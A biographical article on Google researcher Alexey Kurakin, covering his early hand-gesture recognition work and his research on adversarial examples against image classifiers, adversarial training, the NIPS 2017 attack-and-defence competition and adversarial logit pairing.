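# Alexey Kurakin: work on adversarial examples, semi-supervised learning and differential privacy at Google

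## Education, early work and posts at Google

Alexey Kurakin is a research engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, and works on the security and privacy of machine learning. Most of Kurakin's papers are on one of two subjects. The earlier is adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The later is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Between the two, Kurakin worked on several papers about training models with few labelled examples. *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey on private synthetic data by Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), lists Kurakin's affiliation in its July 2026 journal version as Google DeepMind in Mountain View, California.

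### Hand shape and gesture recognition

Kurakin studied at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. IEEE's *Alexey Kurakin* (2023), a speaker page for the engineering society's artificial intelligence conference, lists a doctorate in computer science from the institute. Lessie AI's *Alexey Kurakin*, an aggregator's copy of a career profile, adds bachelor's and master's degrees in applied mathematics and physics and dates his doctoral studies to 2009–2012.

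The publications from those years are about computer vision, specifically how a program can track a hand on camera fast enough for the hand to control a computer. In 2011 Kurakin published a geometric method in *Hand Gesture Recognition Through On-line Skeletonization*, written with Leonid Mestetskiy of Moscow State University, who had developed the underlying theory of skeletons. An ordinary webcam points down at a dark, uniform surface, and the program marks every skin-coloured pixel. It fits a polygon to the edge of the marked region and computes the polygon's skeleton, which consists of the centres of all circles that fit inside the polygon and that no larger circle inside it contains. The skeleton is made up of straight segments and arcs of parabolas, so the program can treat it as a graph, with the radius of the matching circle stored at each point. Small bumps on the outline produce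 spurious branches. The program removes an end branch whenever the remaining circles still reproduce the original shape to within a set distance, two pixels in the paper's example.

To find fingers, the program follows a branch from its loose end to the nearest junction and records the radius R against the distance L covered. R stays small along a finger and grows quickly where the finger meets the palm. The program places the joint where R has reached 2 to 2.5 times its starting value, or where the slope (R<sub>i+1</sub> − R<sub>i−1</sub>) / (L<sub>i+1</sub> − L<sub>i−1</sub>) passes a threshold. It accepts the branch as a finger if the part up to the joint makes up at least 35% of the branch, the width falls within a set range and the branch is long enough.

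Five gestures then control a demonstration program. One visible finger moves the cursor or drags an object, two fingers zoom, and three rotate. A ring of thumb and forefinger grabs an object, and is easy to detect because it forms a closed loop in the graph. Five spread fingers release the object. The computation took about 22 milliseconds a frame, or 45 frames a second, on a desktop processor of the time. Kurakin and Mestetskiy did not report recognition accuracy.

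They planned to add a second camera. Kurakin (2012) did so the following year in a Russian-language article, *Real-time hand gesture recognition by planar and spatial skeletal models*, which used a stereo pair of silhouettes to estimate the 3D positions of the hand and fingertips. The article lists its author only as A. V. Kurakin, but the institute and the method leave little doubt that this is the same person.

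The other gesture system of 2012 came out of Microsoft Research, where Kurakin was an intern from June to August 2011, according to Lessie AI. *A Real Time System for Dynamic Hand Gesture Recognition*, which he wrote with the Microsoft researchers Zhengyou Zhang and Zicheng Liu, describes a program that learned its gestures from recordings. In the Moscow system, Kurakin and Mestetskiy wrote the rule for each gesture by hand. The Microsoft system took its input from the company's Kinect, a depth sensor that measures the distance to each point in view.

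The system first finds the hand, assuming that a single person stands in front of the sensor and holds the hand nearer to it than the arm and body. It joins neighbouring pixels of similar depth into regions, treats the largest region and those close to it as the body, and picks out the parts nearest the sensor. If several candidates remain, it keeps the one it has tracked for the most frames, and it cuts away any forearm at the wrist. It then rotates the hand so that the palm faces the sensor and the hand points upward, and scales it to a standard size. Rotating and scaling the hand raised accuracy by 5 to 27% with the better of the two shape descriptions tested.

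To compute that description for each frame of video, the system divides the image of the hand into pie-shaped sectors and measures the average distance from the centre to the outline in each one. It then compresses these distances to between 10 and 30 numbers and adds the hand's velocity and rotation.

The system recognizes gestures using an action graph, a method that Zhang, Liu and a colleague had published in 2008. In training, it first sorts the frames of all the gestures into clusters, each representing a key posture, and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each cluster. Different gestures can share postures, so the method needs fewer recordings. The system then estimates the probability of moving from posture i to posture j as N<sub>i→j</sub> / N<sub>i</sub>, the number of such moves divided by the number of times i occurred, plus a small constant so that a move absent from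 the recordings does not count as impossible. It keeps one table of these probabilities for each gesture and another for all gestures together. Given a new recording, the system finds the gesture that best accounts for its postures. Kurakin and colleagues compared five ways of calculating this.

For the test, ten people each performed twelve gestures from American Sign Language three times, for 360 recordings in total. The researchers trained the system on nine people and tested it on the tenth, which is a fair test of whether it works for a stranger, and repeated this for five random divisions of the data. The best setting recognised 87.7% of the gestures, where guessing would get about 8%. The other nine results listed in the paper range from 76.6% to 85.8%. The researchers chose the best setting on the same recordings that they used to measure it, so accuracy would probably have been lower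 for a new group of users. Curiously, methods that mostly ignored the order of the postures did better than those that used it. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that some of the twelve signs were recognisable from hand shape alone.

### Posts at Google

According to Lessie AI, Kurakin did a summer internship on Facebook's advertising software in 2012 and joined Google as a software engineer in January 2013. For three years, Kurakin built the servers behind My Maps, a tool for making custom maps, and other map products. In March 2016, Kurakin moved to Google Brain, then Google's deep learning research group, as a senior research engineer. Kurakin's first paper with Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio on adversarial examples came out that July.

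During his early years at Google Brain, Kurakin also worked outside security, co-authoring a 2017 paper on designing image classifiers by evolution. According to its abstract on Google Research's *Alexey Kurakin* page, the program started from trivial networks, mutated them repeatedly, and produced models that rivalled large hand-designed ones, with no human participation after the search began.

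Lessie AI dates Kurakin's promotion to staff research engineer to May 2019. IEEE confirms that Kurakin held that title in the Brain Privacy and Security team by 2023. The conference programme for June of that year shows Kurakin's change of subject in progress, with Kurakin due to speak on differential privacy and synthetic data on the first day and to moderate a panel on adversarial machine learning on the second.

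Google announced in April 2023 that it would combine Brain with DeepMind, and the aggregator Lessie AI lists Kurakin at Google DeepMind from that May. Its profile is second-hand but agrees with first-hand records where they overlap, which is on the institute in Moscow, the work at Microsoft Research, the staff title in 2023 and the present employer. Only Lessie AI gives the latest title, Senior Staff Research Engineer from May 2025. Google's profile page gives no titles or dates.

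### What the author lists show

Nearly all of this research is joint work, which makes it hard to say what Kurakin personally contributed. dblp's *Alexey Kurakin* page, part of a large computer science bibliography, had 27 separate works from 2016 onward when its editors updated it in June 2025, counting a preprint and its published version as one. Kurakin is the first-named author of five:

- the two 2016 papers with Goodfellow and Bengio on adversarial examples;
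- the 2018 report on a competition in adversarial attacks and defences, which has 23 authors;
- a 2022 paper on training image classifiers with differential privacy;
- a 2023 paper on generating private synthetic text.

In machine learning, the person listed first on a paper usually did most of the work. None of these five author lists is in alphabetical order, so the first position probably reflects contribution.

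Kurakin's role in the other 22 papers is harder to infer from the author order. Kurakin comes last on seven of them, and in some laboratories the last place goes to the senior researcher who directed the project, but there is no general rule. Between the preprint and the published version of FixMatch, a well-known 2020 method for learning from few labels, Kurakin moved from seventh to eighth of nine authors and Chun-Liang Li from third to last. A 2024 paper on synthetic text lists its eight authors alphabetically, so Kurakin's fourth place gives no information about contribution. In the survey by Ponomareva and colleagues, Kurakin is twelfth of fifteen authors. It is safest to treat such papers as the work of their teams.

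The dblp bibliography is also incomplete. It lists two papers from 2011, the one on gestures and another with Mestetskiy and Irina Bakina on measuring hand geometry, but neither of the two from 2012.

### Classifiers and how to attack them

The 2012 gesture system was a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, in that case twelve signs. The classifiers in Kurakin's later work are mostly neural networks that label photographs. Such a network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each of three colours. It combines these numbers with its parameters, often millions of them, to compute a probability for each class, and outputs the class with the highest probability.

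Training sets the network's parameters using a measure of error called the loss. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if one number changed a little while the rest stayed fixed. In training, these numbers are the parameters, and the training program repeatedly moves each of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, using many images.

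An attacker can use the same calculation the other way round. The attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g<sub>1</sub>δ<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>δ<sub>2</sub> + … + g<sub>n</sub>δ<sub>n</sub>,

where x is the image, L the loss, g<sub>i</sub> the slope for the i-th number in the image and δ<sub>i</sub> the change to that number. The sum has a great many terms. An image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours contains 268,203 numbers. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, that the slopes have an average size of only 0.001, and that the attacker shifts every number by 0.01 in the harmful direction. The loss then rises by about 2.7, which is enough to bring the probability of the correct class from 0.9 down to about 0.06. No single pixel has changed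 by more than a hundredth of its range. (The formula is an approximation, and real networks depart from it as the changes grow.)

An adversarial example is an input, such as a picture, that has been changed so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too slight for a person to notice, according to the abstracts on the Google Research page. Random noise of the same size usually does much less harm because its effects on the loss largely cancel out.

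An attacker needs the network's parameters to compute the gradient directly. An attack that uses the parameters is called a white-box attack, and one that does not is called a black-box attack. Outsiders attacking a company's product are usually limited to black-box attacks, because they may be able to submit images and see the answers but cannot look inside the model. Keeping the parameters secret might therefore seem to be a good defence.

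It is a weak one, because an adversarial example made for one model tends to fool others, which is called transfer. Attackers can train their own model for the same task, or download one, and use its gradient to alter an image. They then submit the altered image to the model they want to fool. Not every adversarial example transfers, and how many do depends on the two models and on how the attacker altered the image.

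## Attacks on image classifiers and training against them, 2016 to 2018

When Kurakin moved to Google Brain in March 2016, researchers had known for just over two years that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Networks still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so strong that a person could hardly read them, but none after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples.

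In all of this work on neural networks, the attacker gave the network an image file directly and controlled the exact value of every pixel. Someone attacking a robot or a surveillance system would instead have to put an object in front of a camera, and nobody knew whether such delicate changes would still fool the network when the camera captured them.

### The fast gradient sign method and its iterative variants

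The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient only once:

x<sub>adv</sub> = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct class, L the loss and ∇<sub>x</sub>L the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each pixel's gradient to its direction, +1 or −1. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear, no other change within the budget would raise it more.

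Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A picture of a cat scores 1.5. An attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the answer becomes "dog". Randomly raising or lowering each input by 0.02 would typically shift the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much.

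Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. When allowed to change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. The explanation has held up less well than the attack. Common neural networks are made up of many linear pieces, so if the argument were right, an image and its adversarial version should usually lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The cause is still a research question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites five earlier attempts to explain it.

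Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, extended this single-step attack to two multi-step ones. The first, the basic iterative method, repeats the fast method in small steps of size α:

x<sub>0</sub> = x,  x<sub>n+1</sub> = Clip{x<sub>n</sub> + α · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L(x<sub>n</sub>, y))}

After each step, the Clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a loss that curves.

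Neither method controls which wrong answer the network gives. That matters on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard task has 1,000 classes, because an attack that only turns one breed of sled dog into another is not very interesting. The iterative least-likely class method therefore aims for the class y<sub>LL</sub> to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original image. It steps downhill on the loss for that class:

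x<sub>0</sub> = x,  x<sub>n+1</sub> = Clip{x<sub>n</sub> − α · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L(x<sub>n</sub>, y<sub>LL</sub>))}

Kurakin and colleagues measured brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 and changed each pixel's value by 1 per step. They took 20 steps when the total change to any pixel was limited to 16, which a viewer sees as slight noise if at all.

Kurakin and Bengio were at Google Brain when they wrote this paper with Goodfellow, who had left Google for OpenAI in March 2016. Goodfellow returned to Google in March 2017, explaining that his work on adversarial examples had mostly involved collaborating with people there.

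### Photographs of adversarial images

To test whether a camera would undo these attacks, Kurakin and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures to fool Inception v3, a Google image classifier, and printed them on an office printer next to the originals. They photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone under ordinary indoor lighting. A program located the printed codes in the corners of each sheet, corrected the perspective and cropped the individual pictures, which Inception then classified.

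They measured how often this process undid an attack with what they called the destruction rate:

d = Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x<sub>adv</sub>)) · C(T(x<sub>adv</sub>)) / Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x<sub>adv</sub>))

C is 1 if the classifier labels an image correctly and 0 otherwise, T stands for printing, photographing and cropping, and both sums run over all the images. The denominator counts the successful attacks, meaning images that the classifier labelled correctly before the adversarial change and wrongly after it. The numerator counts how many of those images the classifier labelled correctly again after T.

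Each test used 102 images. In one series Kurakin and colleagues drew them at random. In the other, they selected images whose digital versions had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence, as an attacker free to choose a picture might do. The results for a budget of 16 were:

| Attack | Accuracy on files (random images) | Accuracy on photos (random images) | Destruction rate (random images) | Destruction rate (selected images) |
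|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The fast method was thus the most effective attack on printed pictures, although it was the weakest on digital ones. Inception mislabelled nearly two thirds of the photographs of pictures altered with it. The attack didn't cause all of those errors, since Inception also mislabelled about 20% of the photographs of unaltered pictures in the same test. With only 102 images, chance could move any of the accuracy figures by almost 10 percentage points, but the gaps between the methods are much larger.

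Kurakin and colleagues attributed the difference to how fine the changes were. The fast method pushes every pixel to the limit, which produces a coarse and fairly strong pattern. The multi-step attacks make subtler changes that depend on exact pixel values, which a printer and camera do not preserve. Two other results support this explanation. The destruction rate rose when the researchers chose the images on which the multi-step attacks had produced the most confident misclassifications, as one would expect if that confidence came from very precise adjustments. In a separate test on 1,000 images, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely class attacks. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80 to 90% of the multi-step attacks.

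The experiment was easy for the attacker in some ways, because the paper was flat, the camera pointed almost straight at it, and the attack used Inception's own parameters. The attack was also much less effective at smaller budgets. At a budget of 2, Inception correctly labelled 54.5% of the photographs from the fast method, against 65.7% for unaltered pictures. But Kurakin and colleagues had done nothing to help the changes survive, so they regarded their figures as a lower bound on what a purpose-built attack could do. They also fooled a phone app that ran a different model and repeated this live at the GeekPwn event in 2016, but did not measure how often it worked.

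Working at the same time, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with purpose-built printed spectacle frames, which changed only the pixels on the frames but changed those a lot. In a conference talk, *Attacking Machine Learning*, Carlini (2019) showed an example from a 2017 paper by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, in which a classifier labelled a stop sign with stickers on it as a 45 mph sign with 76% confidence. People can easily see the stickers, so this result is about real objects rather than invisible changes.

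### Adversarial training on ImageNet

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a handwritten-digit network's error rate under the fast method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's second 2016 paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, examined whether adversarial training would work on a large network and a thousand classes.

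Kurakin and colleagues trained the network on batches of 32 images and replaced 16 of the images in each batch with adversarial versions, which they computed afresh from the current state of the network. The loss for the batch was

Loss = (Σ<sub>clean</sub> L + λ Σ<sub>adv</sub> L) / ((m − k) + λk)

with m = 32 images, k = 16 of them adversarial, and a weight λ of 0.3, so the adversarial half contributed about 23% of the total weight. Having both kinds of image in every batch was important because the network used batch normalisation, a technique that rescales its internal values according to the average and spread within each batch. The budget also had to vary. A network trained with one fixed budget resisted only that budget, so the program drew a new one between 0 and 16 for each image. Training ran on 50 machines for about 150,000 steps.

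Kurakin and colleagues made the adversarial images with a single step towards the least likely class. Adversarial training raised Inception's accuracy against this attack, at a budget of 16, from 29.5% to 73.9%. Its accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%. On handwritten digits, adversarial training had improved clean accuracy. The team suggested that it helps when a network is memorising a small data set, which is not the main problem on ImageNet.

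This defence gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks. At the same budget, the adversarially trained network labelled 1.5% of images correctly under the iterative least-likely class method, against 0.7% for an ordinary network. Under the basic iterative method it did slightly worse than the ordinary network, at 23.2% against 25.9%. Training on multi-step examples took a lot of computation and did not help either. Kurakin and colleagues thought much larger networks might be necessary, because in their experiments larger adversarially trained networks generally resisted attack better.

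Kurakin and colleagues also measured how often attacks transferred between networks. Of the images that fooled one network, 47 to 59% also fooled another when made with the fast method, compared with 30 to 46% for the basic iterative method and 9 to 15% for the iterative least-likely class method. An attacker without access to a network's parameters would therefore do best with a single-step attack such as the fast method, which the adversarially trained network could resist. The team reasonably concluded that adversarial training gave indirect protection against black-box attacks, but that conclusion was overturned within a year.

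### Label leaking

An early sign that good scores against single-step attacks could mislead was in the same paper. When Kurakin and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method for both training and testing, the network did better on adversarial images than on clean ones:

| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (uses the true label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
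| Single step to least likely class (does not) | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The fast method computes its change from the correct label in a simple and predictable way, so the pattern it adds to the picture carries information about that label. A network that sees enough of these patterns in training can learn to identify the label from them, and can then score higher on attacked pictures even though the attack has not made the pictures themselves easier to recognise. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. It disappeared when they used a multi-step attack, presumably because its patterns are more varied.

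Kurakin and his coauthors also found label leaking in the digit classifier from 2014, but it affected at most 79 of 10,000 test images, too few for it to have been noticed earlier.

Their remedy was to keep the true label out of the attack. For testing, they recommended using the network's own most likely label instead. That version worked poorly for training, giving 40.0% accuracy under the fast method with a perturbation limit of 16, only slightly above the 36.7% of a network trained without adversarial examples. For training, they recommended a step towards either the least likely class or a random one, both of which gave about 72%.

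### Ensemble Adversarial Training

Removing the label left a deeper problem unsolved. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the previous year's ImageNet defence had worked partly by weakening the attack used to train and test it. Goodfellow, by then back at Google Brain, was also an author. He and Kurakin were two of the three people who had reached the earlier conclusion that this paper overturned.

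Ideally, adversarial training would minimise the loss on the worst image within the budget. Finding that image takes a lot of computation, so single-step training minimises the loss on the image that a single-step attack produces. Training can reduce this loss by making the network hard to fool. It can also make the loss curve so sharply around each training image that the gradient there no longer points towards harmful changes, and the attack then produces harmless images on which the loss is low. Tramèr and colleagues called this second outcome a degenerate minimum. The training objective does not favour the first outcome over the second, and the parameters being trained also determine the gradient that the attack uses.

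Their measurements suggest that this happened to the Inception network from 2016. The single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradient was larger on average than before, but it had become a poor indicator of how to change an image to raise the loss. At a budget of 16, an attack using this gradient produced errors on 26.6% of images, while an attack that needed no access to the trained network, using the gradient of an undefended Inception v4 instead, produced errors on 36.3%.

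Tramèr and colleagues then found a cheap way round the defence. They moved every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, to get away from the sharply curved region, and only then computed the gradient and spent the other half. For the fast method, this gives

x′ = x + α · sign(r),  x<sub>adv</sub> = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇<sub>x′</sub>L(x′, y))

where r is random noise and α, here half of ε, is the size of the random step. The same random start raised the error rate of the least-likely class attack on the trained network from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps gave only 58.3%, so for the first step a random direction was better than the network's own gradient.

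For each batch, the new defence picks at random either the network in training or one of several networks that are already trained, and uses that network's gradient to make the adversarial images. The already trained networks do not change, so the network in training cannot lower its loss on their images by distorting its own gradient. Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, those images are still a fair approximation of the ones that the network in training would misclassify.

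For the test, Tramèr and colleagues transferred a range of single-step and multi-step attacks from three networks that had played no part in training, and recorded the worst result for each defended model. The table gives error rates on ImageNet at a budget of 16, so lower is better:

| Network and training | Clean images | Single-step white-box attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
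| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The ensemble-trained networks lost a little accuracy on clean images and some resistance to white-box attacks, but became much more resistant to transferred attacks. Adding one more pre-trained network to the Inception v3 ensemble barely helped, lowering the worst error on transferred attacks from 34.0% to 33.4% while raising the white-box error to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues took this as evidence that the benefit came mainly from separating the attack from the network being trained, and much less from using a variety of networks. The Inception ResNet v2 version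 won the first defence round of the NIPS 2017 competition.

Ensemble adversarial training defended only against attackers who lacked the model's parameters. White-box attacks with several steps, or with a random start, lowered accuracy about as much as before. Training directly on the random-start attack also seemed unpromising, since a digit classifier trained that way kept only 18.0% accuracy against a 20-step attack. In an April 2020 update to the paper, however, Tramèr and colleagues reported that Eric Wong and others had made a similar single-step method nearly as good as multi-step training by tuning the step sizes and stopping early.

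In the same update, Tramèr and colleagues withdrew much of their claim about black-box attacks, changing "strong robustness" in the abstract to "stronger". The low transfer rates of 2016 turned out to be specific to the multi-step attacks used then. Other researchers made such attacks transfer far better by adding momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, by randomly varying the image between steps, or by making more use of the gradient that flows through a network's shortcut connections. The last method, from a 2020 paper by Wu and colleagues, cut the accuracy of the best ensemble-trained network to 22%, compared with 73% under the strongest attack in the original tests. Ensemble training still helped somewhat against the newer attacks, but multi-step adversarial training, which others had by then got working on ImageNet, had superseded it.

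## Testing defences and learning from few labels, 2017 to 2022

In 2017, researchers who proposed a defence usually also chose the attacks used to test it, as Tramèr, Kurakin and their coauthors had done with Ensemble Adversarial Training. Over the next two years, Kurakin helped organise two competitions and write a set of guidelines, all meant to make such tests more demanding, and also co-developed a defence that failed one such test.

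### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain ran a competition for NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference, in which independent teams attacked one another's defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes its three tracks. Teams in the non-targeted track wrote programs that altered images so that a classifier would give any wrong answer. In the targeted track, the classifier had to give a specific wrong answer, and in the defence track, teams submitted the classifiers to be attacked. The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The attack programs could not query the defences or see their parameters, so they depended entirely on transfer from other classifiers.

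For the final, the organisers collected 5,000 new images that fitted ImageNet's classes and kept them secret. Each attack had 500 seconds to alter a batch of 100 images. The perturbation budget for each batch was 4, 8, 12 or 16, chosen at random, and the organisers cut back any change that exceeded it. They then ran every defence on every attack's images and scored each defence d as

score(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) Σ<sub>a∈A</sub> Σ<sub>k=1…N</sub> [d(a(I<sub>k</sub>)) = y<sub>k</sub>]

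where A is the set of attacks, N the number of images and y<sub>k</sub> the correct class of image I<sub>k</sub>. The square bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the score is the average accuracy over all attacks. Attacks earned points in the same way, for each image and defence on which they succeeded.

A team from Tsinghua University called TSAIL won all three tracks. Its non-targeted attack succeeded 78.2% of the time, against 34.6% for the best of the organisers' own baseline attacks, and its targeted attack 40.2% of the time, against 20.0%. After the competition, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

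| Defence | Final rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 (baseline) | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The average overstates the defences' strength because it counts weak attacks as much as strong ones. Against the strongest attack, which a real attacker would choose, the winning defence would have classified only about one image in eight correctly. No entry scored above 53.6% by that measure. The ensemble-trained network, which had won the first round, finished far down the list. However, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, report that all ten top defence teams used some form of ensemble adversarial training.

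TSAIL's defence put a second neural network, a denoiser, in front of the classifier to estimate the adversarial noise in an image and subtract it. To train the denoiser, TSAIL fed the cleaned image and the original to a classifier and minimised the difference between its internal activations in a late layer, rather than the difference between the images' pixels. Those activations matter more for the final answer than exact pixel values do. According to the team's paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the entry averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and the training images came from 14 kinds of attack.

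The winning attacks added momentum to the basic iterative method from Kurakin's 2016 work. That method follows the gradient of one network so closely that the result often fails to fool another. TSAIL's version keeps a running total g of the gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

g<sub>t+1</sub> = μ · g<sub>t</sub> + ∇<sub>x</sub>L(x<sub>t</sub>, y) / ‖∇<sub>x</sub>L(x<sub>t</sub>, y)‖<sub>1</sub>,  x<sub>t+1</sub> = Clip{x<sub>t</sub> + α · sign(g<sub>t+1</sub>)}

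The division scales every gradient to the same size, so that no single step dominates. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) gives the settings for the non-targeted entry as ten steps and μ = 1, so earlier gradients keep their full weight. The attack combined the outputs of eight networks and attacked them together, on the reasoning that an image that fools all eight will probably fool a ninth. Targeted attacks did not transfer in the team's experiments, so for that track TSAIL attacked a few widely used networks directly, which worked whenever a defender had built on one of them.

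Kurakin also helped organise a follow-up, which Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*. They thought it was much too easy to defend against attacks that cannot query the model. In the new contest, an attack could query the model with up to 1,000 images for each original picture and receive its decision each time. The score was the median size of the smallest change that fooled a model, so withstanding weak attacks did not improve a defence's score.

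### Adversarial Logit Pairing

Between the two competitions, Kurakin worked on a defence against white-box attacks with Goodfellow and Harini Kannan, then in Google Brain's residency programme. In 2017 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had trained networks to classify digits and small photographs using examples generated by a multi-step attack with a random start, usually called projected gradient descent. No attempt to break these networks had succeeded, but nobody had yet trained an ImageNet network this way. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training on a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as long.

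Kannan and colleagues trained on 53 machines with one graphics processor each. Fifty contributed to every update and three were spares. Each of the fifty handled 32 images, for a batch of 1,600, and training took about six days. With this method alone, Inception v3 correctly labelled only 3.9% of images under white-box attack at a budget of 16, compared with 1.5% for the single-step training of 2016.

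They then added a term to the loss. Logits are the raw scores that a network computes for each class before it converts them to probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the network when an image and its adversarial version get different logits:

Loss = J + λ · (1/m) Σ<sub>i</sub> D(f(x<sub>i</sub>), f(x̃<sub>i</sub>))

J is the usual adversarial training loss, m is the number of pairs and λ is the weight of the penalty. D measures the squared difference between f(x<sub>i</sub>), the logits for a clean image, and f(x̃<sub>i</sub>), the logits for its adversarial version. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat logits of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and gives the attacked version logits of 2 and 1. The network classifies both images correctly, but the squared difference is 16, and training makes the two sets of logits more similar. Kannan and colleagues hoped that this would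 teach the network to rely on features that the attack doesn't change, such as the position of a cat's ears.

The reported accuracy under white-box attack rose to 27.9%, with 72% on clean images. This would have been a large advance, since every earlier ImageNet defence had failed on about 99% of images under strong multi-step attacks, but the strongest attack in the tests took only ten steps. Pairing the logits of two unrelated clean images, with random noise added in training, also seemed to protect a network. On photographs of house numbers it gave 39.1% accuracy under attack, not far below the 44.4% from multi-step adversarial training. In hindsight this result looks like a warning, because it is hard to see why giving a 3 and a 7 similar logits should make either harder to attack.

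Four months later, three researchers at MIT tested the ImageNet network that the Google team had released. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) first ran the team's evaluation code with 100 attack steps instead of the default 20, which lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of the attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At a budget of 16, the network labelled 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label on 98.6%. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

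Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier and lower close to the image. In those cases the gradient was a poorer guide for attacks, which needed more steps but still found adversarial examples. Single-step training had failed in a similar way in 2016. Engstrom and colleagues also objected that the Google team had trained and tested only against targeted attacks, which are harder for the attacker and therefore easier to resist.

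The Google team acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but replied that the published figures came from different models, which it had not released and was still investigating. The 0.6% therefore applies to the released network, not to the one behind the 27.9%. This leaves the original claim unconfirmed, and the team did not explain in its reply why the unreleased models should have held up against a longer attack. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), a second critique, appeared that October.

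### Guidelines for testing, and robustness today

The following February, Anish Athalye, one of the three MIT critics, joined Kurakin and Goodfellow as a coauthor of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). The paper lists common errors in testing defences and ways to catch them. Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain led the work. Kurakin is listed last of nine authors, in an order that reflects how much each contributed to the text.

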